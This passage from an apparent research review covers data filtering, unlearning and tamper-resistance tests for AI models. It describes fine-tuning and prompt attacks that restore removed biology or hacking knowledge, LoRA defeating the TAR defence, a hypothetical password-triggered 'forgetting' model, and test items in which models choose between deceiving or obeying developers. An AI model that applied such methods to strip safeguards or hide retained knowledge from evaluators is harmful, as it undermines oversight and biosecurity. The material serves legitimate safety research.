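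Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in their filtered language models, where larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to recover. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Suppose a model ten times as large needs three times as much data to recover. The share would fall by 70% if the model also had ten times as much pretraining data, but would triple if it had the same amount. Proteins may also behave differently from text.

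Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of restoring a model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest models, it rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model with 40 billion parameters, as many as the largest Evo 2, would cost about $600 to $1,050. That would deter very few people with the skill to do it.

### Useful signals without retraining

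Some ability to work with viruses survives filtering, even if nobody retrains the model. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. When they ranked mutations in human viruses by the model's own probabilities, the average correlation with laboratory results was only 0.034. They then fitted a linear probe to the unchanged model's activations, using about 4% of the laboratory results. On the remaining mutations, the probe's correlation was 0.159, about the same as that of an ESM-2 model trained without a filter.

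The comparison with ESM-2 favors the probe, because ESM-2 made its predictions without seeing any laboratory results. Wei and colleagues included a better control, a probe fitted in the same way to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Evo 2's probe did 53% better, which implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama. So roughly two thirds of the 0.159 was available from a model with no special training in genetics, and Evo 2 contributed the rest. Evo 2 had a larger advantage, 0.46 against about 0.26, in a test of how deadly influenza strains are to mice, but that test covered only one kind of virus.

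These signals could appear even if the filter caught all the viral data. Viral proteins are made of the same amino acids as other proteins and are subject to the same physical constraints, so general knowledge of biology partly carries over. In one of Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, the largest model trained with the widest exclusion had a correlation of 0.141 on viral mutations, more than half the unfiltered model's 0.257.

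They also fine-tuned this filtered model on mutations in non-viral proteins only, and its score on viral mutations rose to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the apparent recovery therefore came from the model getting better at predicting mutations in general.

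A low score based on a model's own probabilities can thus understate what someone with the weights can get out of the model. The practical danger from Evo 2 still seems small. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson say that correlations of around 0.2 are far too low for reliable misuse. Black and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored only part of Evo 2's ability to predict mutations in an unfamiliar virus, and that a purpose-built tool did much better.

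### Controlling access to data and models

When a language model quickly relearns a subject it was made to unlearn, the knowledge probably never left its weights. The protein models had learned some general biology that applies to viruses, but the rest was missing from their weights, and fine-tuning had to teach it to them. The filter worked in that sense, but it didn't give the developer lasting control, because the missing data are public and fine-tuning a model on them costs less than $80.

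The $80 excludes the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this reasonable for proteins, since most of the relevant data are already public. It also excludes the skill required, though lack of skill may be becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a policy analysis, lists help from language models in removing such safeguards as one of the risks, and concludes that filters slow down or deter misuse but don't block it. However, none of these tests measures the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to convert a change in loss or correlation into a level of biological risk.

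They suggest that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data needed to train them for dangerous uses. Their results give some reason to think controlling data could work. When they left out only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter models got worse mainly on those families, so learning about other viruses did little to make up for the missing data. But a restriction would probably have to cover whole groups of related viruses, because Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on a species' close relatives quickly taught it to predict that species, which it had never seen. Transfer to more distant relatives was much weaker.

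Restrictions can't recall data that people have already copied, so they would work best for data that nobody has published yet. They would also have to apply to more than one developer. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models trained on data that include human pathogens. It describes the risk as low because the models produce numerical summaries of proteins instead of new sequences.

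A company can control access to a model by keeping its weights private or limiting who can have them, which lets it check what users ask for. According to *ESMC 6B*, Biohub assessed the risks of its 6-billion-parameter protein model and then released the weights openly. Biohub's online platform restricts requests that involve controlled pathogens and toxins, but those checks don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded copy.

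## Filtering text to prevent a skill or a tendency

Developers who filter out dangerous biology or viral proteins want to keep a model from learning particular information. They may also want to prevent a skill, such as breaking into computers, or a tendency, such as insulting people. Deciding what to filter is harder in these cases, because a skill draws on abilities that a model also needs for harmless work, and a tendency may need hardly any special knowledge.

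### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

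Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at hacking as this later training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security text in mid-training, a stage that follows most of pretraining and uses more selective data. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

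Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that it shouldn't. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for four models. The last column is an inference from those scores.

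| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four percentages match a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has about 21 tasks. If it has exactly 21, the model solved only two fewer without the security material, a difference that could easily be chance.

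Taken at face value, the removal undid about a sixth of the model's gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). The effect on a single attempt may be somewhat larger, because allowing three attempts can narrow the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 42%.

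Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over*, quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a weaker goal than making the model unable to hack. A model that solves four fifths of the tasks can meet that standard if other available models do better. By Moonshot's count, the removal took K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's model to just below it.

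### Why most of the skill remained

General coding ability is one possible explanation. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, use software tools, and try again when something fails. Ordinary programming tasks train all of these skills, and Moonshot kept those tasks.

Another of Moonshot's results makes this less obvious. On its internal test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, only about five points more than Kimi K3, while its hacking score rose by almost 48 points even without the security material. But scores on different tests aren't on a common scale, and a small gain in reliability can matter a lot when many steps must go right. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from 36% to 82%.

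There are other possible explanations. The filter may have missed a lot of security material. K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, so it probably kept what Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining, which filtering later stages can't remove. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, so the model needs to remember less. Similarly, the filtered biology models could answer questions when the prompt contained the right abstract.

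Moonshot's comparison varied only the security material, so it can't separate these explanations. It does suggest that the company's diagnosis was incomplete, since most of the improvement remained after removing the two sources it had identified. It would be more informative to train a model without security text from the start and then vary the amount of general coding practice. If hacking ability still rose with coding practice, the general explanation would be much stronger.

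The scores also measure the unmodified model. Someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on security material would need to regain only 9.5 points.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to control

When the aim is to prevent a tendency, leaving out the bad examples may even be counterproductive. Lee, Bai and colleagues found that training GPT-2 medium to be less toxic barely changed the weights that produce insults. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this as a reason to try adding toxic text instead of filtering it out. They argued that if later training can't erase a model's knowledge of toxicity, it might help to make that knowledge clearer so that developers can control it more precisely.

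Their argument starts from the fact that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max over all other concepts j of |v(i) · v(j)|,

where v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for casual speech, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity also makes it less able to write casually. In a tiny model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more data about it.

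They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Linear probes recognised toxic text better in the model with 25% than in the model with none, but only by about one percentage point on average. The 25% model also had more attention heads that were especially good at recognising toxic text, and those heads matter for the next step.

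That step was steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its weights alone. In simplified form, the researchers replaced the activation h of each of 30 attention heads with

h′ = h + s × v,

where v points away from toxicity and s sets the strength. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts, using prompts from a collection called ToxiGen. An automatic tool rated toxicity from 0 to 100. The loss is for ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

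| Steering | Toxicity, clean text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. A developer who used toxicity before steering as a proxy would choose the clean text and get the worse result. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

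The advantage is less clear on a second set of prompts. Medium steering gave the 4chan model a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering gave the clean model 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, which is nearly the same trade-off. The researchers also attacked both models with 200 prompts optimised to draw out harmful replies. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

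Other methods of reducing toxicity gave mixed results. After preference training with DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6, so the 4chan posts made little difference.

Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so adding 4chan posts also made the training data larger and more varied. Adding the same amount of unusual but harmless text instead would show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity itself. The benefit also depends on the steering, which anyone who has the weights can leave out. They would then have the more toxic of the two models.

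### Safety pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with several ways of teaching a model about harmful material. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled and used it to filter 600 billion tokens of web text. Because deleting everything harmful would also delete useful information, they had another model rewrite much of the harmful text with explanations. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

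They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics. They also inserted a marker into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure favours continuations that are unlikely to lead to the marker, so this part of the method works only because the model has seen harmful text and learned to associate it with the marker.

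Attacks on the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. This drop came from all the methods combined, most of which add text instead of removing it.

Filtering alone looks less effective. O'Brien and colleagues point out that in both Maini's and Li's experiments, models trained on filtered text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models further, the filtered versions didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour could still trigger it.

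This contrasts sharply with the same researchers' biology filter, which held up against thousands of steps of fine-tuning. But the comparison is imperfect because Maini's models are about a quarter the size, their training text went through a different filter, and they had safety training, which the biology models did not.

### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Safety researchers worry less about rudeness than about the possibility that an AI system might deceive its developers or resist being shut down. The web contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that do these things, and a model trained on this text might learn that AI systems behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

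The baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with some further training. For a second model, the researchers used keyword lists to remove most discussion of AI and stories about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the training data. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

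The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is asked to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions show whether the effect carries over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of bad choices before any safety training.

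| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the baseline model only weakly preferred the good option. The added bad examples merely removed that preference on the article questions. Removing discussion of AI helped noticeably, but adding good examples helped about twice as much. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

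These figures are only a rough comparison of removing bad examples with adding good ones, because the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including examples of good behaviour. Many of the added examples describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so they also teach a model what that option is. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about such decisions.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same safety training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model that had read extra bad examples throughout pretraining now did better than the baseline. This resembles Li's result with 4chan, and the researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But when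 they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm could outlast the safety training.

Good examples also worked when they were added late. After safety training, a model trained on them throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model given them only in the last 1% of its training. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

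A model's choice between two written options is also only a loose indication of what it would do with real tools and a real opportunity to deceive. A model could learn from thousands of similar stories that the AI picks the well-behaved option, and still act differently in a situation that doesn't resemble them. The researchers acknowledge that their models are too weak for more realistic tests. They also trained only one model per condition, since each took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

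### Does the difference lie in precise knowledge?

To explain why filtering worked on biology but not on toxicity, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it can durably prevent a model from learning precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Tendencies, such as toxicity or attempting to comply with harmful requests, don't require precise knowledge, and a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour before it can learn to avoid it.

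There is good reason to expect this difference. If filtering keeps a model from learning a fact about a virus, the model can only guess when someone asks for it. But filtering out examples of harmful requests doesn't determine how the model will respond when it receives one, and a general habit of following instructions may be enough to make it try to help.

Tice's filtered model doesn't fit the hypothesis neatly. Filtering reduced its bad choices by roughly a third on one set of questions and by nearly half on the other, even though these choices reflect a tendency. If the improvement turned out to be easy to undo, the hypothesis could still hold for lasting protection, but it would underestimate how much filtering improves a model's initial behaviour.

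Hacking falls between the two kinds of target. It requires some precise knowledge, such as how particular kinds of flaws work, and a lot of general ability with code. The hypothesis predicts that a filter would remove only some of the skill, as happened with K3.1 Pro. That result supports the hypothesis only weakly, because a filter that missed half the security material, or came too late in training, could have had the same effect.

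Skills are not always hard to filter. The small arithmetic model that Lee, Foote and colleagues trained without multiplication or division was slow to learn them afterwards, even though it had practised addition and subtraction. GPT-2, however, picked up some French despite a filter. The difference may depend on how much of a skill a model can learn from the remaining text, directly or through related abilities. A model probably learns much more about hacking from programming than about division from addition.

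The hypothesis also combines precision and rarity, which usually occur together. Researchers could separate them by filtering out a vague habit that appears in few documents, such as an unusual way of flattering the reader, and a precise fact that appears in many. If filtering durably prevented the rare habit but kept failing on the common fact because the filter missed some mentions, rarity would explain the results better than the distinction between knowledge and tendencies.

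A more direct test would train two models of the same size in the same way, removing toxic text from one model's training data and dangerous biology from the other's with equally good filters, and then fine-tune each model on the kind of text it had missed. The hypothesis predicts that toxicity would return much sooner than knowledge of the biology. If both took about as long to return, the hypothesis would be wrong about toxicity. If the biology returned after a little fine-tuning on unrelated text, the hypothesis would also be wrong about precise knowledge.

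## What a developer may claim after a removal test

After unlearning a subject or filtering it out, a developer has to tell customers, regulators or the public what the removal achieved. A statement such as "the model no longer knows virology" can mean several things, and some need much more evidence than others. The table lists five possible claims, roughly in order of how hard they are to support.

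| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not answer when asked | A low score on the test questions, with general ability intact | Other wordings, formats and languages |
| It does not answer when asked differently | Low scores on rewordings, translations, indirect questions and prompts written to extract the answer | Quantization, and anyone who can change the weights |
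| Recovering the knowledge costs at least a stated amount | Repeated relearning tests by people trying to break this particular treatment | Untried attacks, and cheaper computing later |
| The model resembles an oracle model inside as well as in its outputs | Comparison with several oracle models, and relearning no faster than theirs | Whatever the oracle models can do |
| The harmful behaviour is under control | Tests of the behaviour itself, including with tools and with the missing information supplied | Situations the tests don't reproduce, and models that recognise tests |

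A claim lower in the table doesn't always imply the ones above it. An oracle model may answer some forbidden questions because the information remains elsewhere in its training text. A company that supervises a closed model well may control the model's behaviour even though the weights contain the knowledge.

A developer who claims that removed knowledge would take a certain amount of effort to recover can specify that effort and the attacker's tools, as the rating of a safe does. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The details matter because estimates of the computing cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter range from about $50 to $200. The higher figure comes from *tamper resistance is a moving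 target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The result of a removal test can depend on the language of the questions. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated the TOFU questions about invented authors and made a Llama 3 model unlearn some of those authors in English. TOFU's forget-quality test compares the model with one that never learned about them. The Llama model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script.

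Failing that test doesn't mean the model gave the answers. When Gupta and colleagues translated their questions, only 3% of the replies leaked anything. Lizzo and Heck also report this result for just one unlearning method, so it shows that a test in one language can mislead, but not how often.

### Scores that reward blocking

In most evaluations, a fact counts as forgotten if the model fails to reproduce a reference answer. *Position* argues that this favours methods that block answers over methods that remove what the model learned, because blocking answers is enough to improve the score.

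ROUGE, a common score, measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "She was born in Porto". An oracle model that has never heard of the author might guess "She was born in Lisbon", which matches four of the five words. A model that refuses to answer might match none, so by this score it would appear to have forgotten more than the oracle, which never had the knowledge.

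Benchmarks differ in how well they guard against this. TOFU includes a comparison with a retrained model, but *Position* notes that several later papers used TOFU's questions without the comparison and only counted failures to answer. MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, uses a retrained model to check for privacy leaks, but its memorisation measure treats less word overlap as better. RWKU, which covers knowledge about famous people, and WMDP have no retrained model. A low WMDP score can therefore support a claim about reduced performance, but it can't establish that the training data has lost its influence.

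Removal is harder to verify when the data taught the model a general skill. *Position* describes a hypothetical company that trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and then has to remove their influence. The model might fail every problem in that collection and still reason better because it was trained on the solutions. To check for this, the company would have to test the model on new problems and compare it with a model that was not trained on the solutions.

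In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores carry over to related text. For each forget set, they generated text that a model could learn from the set but with quite different wording. They tried three models, three datasets, two unlearning methods and seven metrics. In 61.1% of cases, the metric gave noticeably different results on the forget set and the related text, mostly indicating less forgetting on the related text. Some of that gap may be legitimate, since a model that never read a novel could still predict fan fiction about it from other sources. Without an oracle model, it's hard to say how much unlearning should have affected the related text.

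### Checking the metrics

Researchers can test a metric by applying it to models whose training data they know. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on text containing the facts to be forgotten, and 30 on similar text without them. A good metric should give higher scores to the models that learned the facts.

They also examined roughly 400 unlearned models. For each metric, they kept the models that still worked and that the metric scored as having forgotten, then quantized these models or retrained them on the forget set to check whether the result held. The table shows five of the twelve metrics. In the last two columns, 1 is the best score. For relearning, a score of 1 means that the unlearned models learned the facts no faster than a model that had never seen them.

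| Metric | What it measures | Separates the two groups (AUROC) | Holds after quantization | Holds after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of the right answer relative to wrong ones | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | Words shared with the reference answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
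| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference | Whether a low loss suggests that the text was in the training data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength did best overall. Membership inference, which researchers often use to test for privacy leaks, separated the two groups well but was unreliable after quantization. A metric needs to do well on both kinds of test, because one that gave every model the same score would be perfectly stable but couldn't separate the groups.

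Dorna and colleagues then used the better metrics to compare unlearning methods. On their combined forgetting score, where higher means less sign of the knowledge, gradient difference got 0.97 and SimNPO got 0.32. The retrained model, which never learned the facts, got 0.31. A developer who maximised the score would choose gradient difference and get a model that behaves quite unlike the retrained one.

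SimNPO ranked first once the researchers also counted privacy and general ability, although other ways of combining the scores changed the order. Gupta's prompts still drew apparent leaks from a SimNPO model most of the time, so a good ranking is weak evidence that a model will withstand determined questioning. Dorna and colleagues also validated the metrics on invented facts that a small model had learned in fine-tuning, so the metrics may track knowledge from pretraining less well.

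### Comparison with retrained models

The oracle-matching experiment with Korean showed that two models can have nearly the same outputs and still differ inside. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied this in image classifiers, which take little enough compute to retrain many times. They removed one class of pictures, such as airplanes, and trained networks from scratch without it. They trained ten because even two retrained networks differ somewhat.

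To compare networks, they used centred kernel alignment,

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ ÷ (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖).

X and Y hold the two networks' activations for the same pictures, and XXᵀ records how similar one network's activations are for each pair of pictures. The result is 1 if both networks have the same pattern of similarities. The table gives some results for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on other classes | Similarity to retrained networks on removed class |
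|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained network | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 |

All three unlearning methods (the last three rows) look successful when judged by accuracy. But compared with the original network, the SSD network was only slightly closer internally to the retrained ones, and the other two were further away.

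An internal difference from retrained networks doesn't prove that knowledge remains. If someone multiplied a retrained network's activations by an invertible matrix and had the final layer reverse the operation, the activations would look different, but the outputs would stay the same and the network would contain no more knowledge. Amnesiac's very low similarity may likewise reflect disruption more than retained knowledge. A mismatch is still a reason to run a relearning test, because Yong and colleagues report that the mismatches they found came with faster recovery. They also caution that falling within the normal range of retrained networks doesn't prove that a network forgot everything.

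Developers of large language models can rarely afford even one oracle model. *Position* recommends that they use the closest substitute, such as a saved copy from before the unwanted data entered training or a smaller retrained model, and explain how far it can replace an oracle model.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a measure that needs no oracle. They asked a model questions about a named subject, asked them again with the identity removed, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Across many questions, the differences pointed in similar directions when the model knew the subject, such as Harry Potter, but scattered when the subject was an invented author. This held in all ten models tested.

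After unlearning, prompts that contained examples tended to recover less of the removed knowledge when scatter was higher (rank correlation −0.51). But the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack, so scatter can't yet replace relearning tests. It could also become a target for optimisation. A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* advises caution about judging a model by its internals when the unlearning method has optimised against the same measure, and trusts fine-tuning more.

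### Training against the relearning test

Relearning tests can become targets too. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning. It first applies ordinary unlearning and then minimises

Loss = λ₁ × average over attacks of L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × Loss(retain).

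Here attack(θ) is the weights after simulated fine-tuning by an attacker, and L is low when the attacked model still does badly on the forbidden subject. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. At each step the program simulates some attacks, measures how well they worked, and adjusts the original weights to make the attacks less effective.

The first choice of L rewarded a high loss for the attacker. The model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the loss fell and stayed low, a small case of Goodhart's law inside the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues then switched to rewarding uncertainty about the next token, which held the simulated attacker back throughout the attack.

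TAR's developers tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including many not used in training, and found far more resistance than with earlier methods. They had added some of the attacks after these broke earlier versions of TAR. That is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it means the final tests were not fully independent of the method.

Qi and colleagues re-tested the released TAR model. The version of the TAR paper they used claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They first repeated three of the original attacks. In the original results, two had left accuracy on WMDP's biology questions at chance, and the third had raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The highest accuracy for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score before unlearning.

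The original numbers fell within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single trial misses the weakness 70% of the time, but five trials all miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Attackers can keep their best attempt, so an attacker's best result matters more than the typical one.

Averaging hid another weakness, the defence's vulnerability to LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that LoRA largely defeated the defence, but their main result was an average over 28 attacks, of which two used LoRA and 20 were versions of the same attack. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%, which looks like almost complete success.

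An earlier TAR model failed in a simpler way. It scored about 25% when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the replies, it scored more than 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found that the retain set included biology text by mistake, and they released a corrected model that didn't have this problem.

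The corrected model often gave garbled replies to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects, 18.8% instead of 4.3% on one test.

Fine-tuning the TAR model on its own retain set, which should contain none of the forbidden knowledge, largely restored its WMDP score, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked mainly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, because a steadier attack succeeded consistently. They found similar problems in RepNoise, which Deeb and Roger had also undone.

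These results rule out the strong claim for TAR, but a defence that makes some attacks fail may still make a successful attack take more effort. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state which changes to the weights a defence should withstand, and that testers design attacks specifically for that defence.

Researchers have since tried to standardise such testing. Earlier papers had used different attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. *TamperTest* follows a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of checking it only before and after. If developers start tuning defences to these benchmarks, evaluators will need to keep some attacks secret.

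A defence that resisted fine-tuning could make relearning tests misleading. A comment on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a hypothetical model that "forgets" hazardous facts unless the prompt contains a password. If nobody could fine-tune it into revealing the facts, a relearning test would not detect them, even though they were still in the weights. Relearning tests are informative about removal only because models resist fine-tuning poorly.

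### How well tampering predicts other failures

Testing a model with prompts reveals only the failures that testers find. Engineers face a similar problem, so they test structures under heavier loads than they expect in use. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing a model's weights or activations could serve the same purpose for AI.

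One study applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and saved eight versions from each method, taken at different stages. Adding one released TAR model brought the total to 65. The study tested five kinds of attack that use prompts and six that tamper with the model. It also gave each treated model an unlearning score, on which the original model gets 0 and a model gets 1 if it does no better than guessing on WMDP's biology questions and has lost no general ability. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the best-scoring version from some of the methods.

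| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

Circuit breaking had the highest unlearning score and resisted prompts almost perfectly, but tampering restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Only the TAR model resisted tampering, and it could barely write fluently. Every fine-tuning attack took 16 steps or fewer, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

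Tampering attacks directly measure the risk from people who download open weights. For closed models, they are useful if they reveal weaknesses that a future prompt might exploit. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private prompt attack, which most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

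Che and colleagues also tried to predict the worst result that prompts would produce on each model. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 with four predictors taken only from other prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, which rose from about 59% to 69%. This is a useful gain, but nearly a third of the variation remains unexplained.

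Getting 60 out of 65 right doesn't mean the method will be right 92% of the time elsewhere. The models were all made from one original, and most were in groups of eight that had the same treatment, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. On nine other models, eight of which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning also tended to beat prompts, but there were too few models to show a clear correlation.

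Tampering is also designed to be a cautious test. If fine-tuning recovers little of the removed knowledge, a developer has some reason to expect that prompts will recover little too. If it recovers a lot, as with circuit breaking, the model still has the knowledge, but there may be no prompt that can reach it. A company with a closed model might reasonably treat such a result as a warning and keep testing.

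Developers have not always run these tests, even where the need is obvious. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering in its pre-release safety tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

### Whether the knowledge has to leave the weights

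Some developers and researchers think suppression is enough when a company keeps a model's weights private and supervises its use. Outsiders then can't fine-tune the model unless the company offers fine-tuning as a service, and the company can screen requests, close accounts and fix leaks as it finds them. *Position* accepts that not answering is often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs. Anthropic's reported preference for classifiers over filtering follows similar reasoning.

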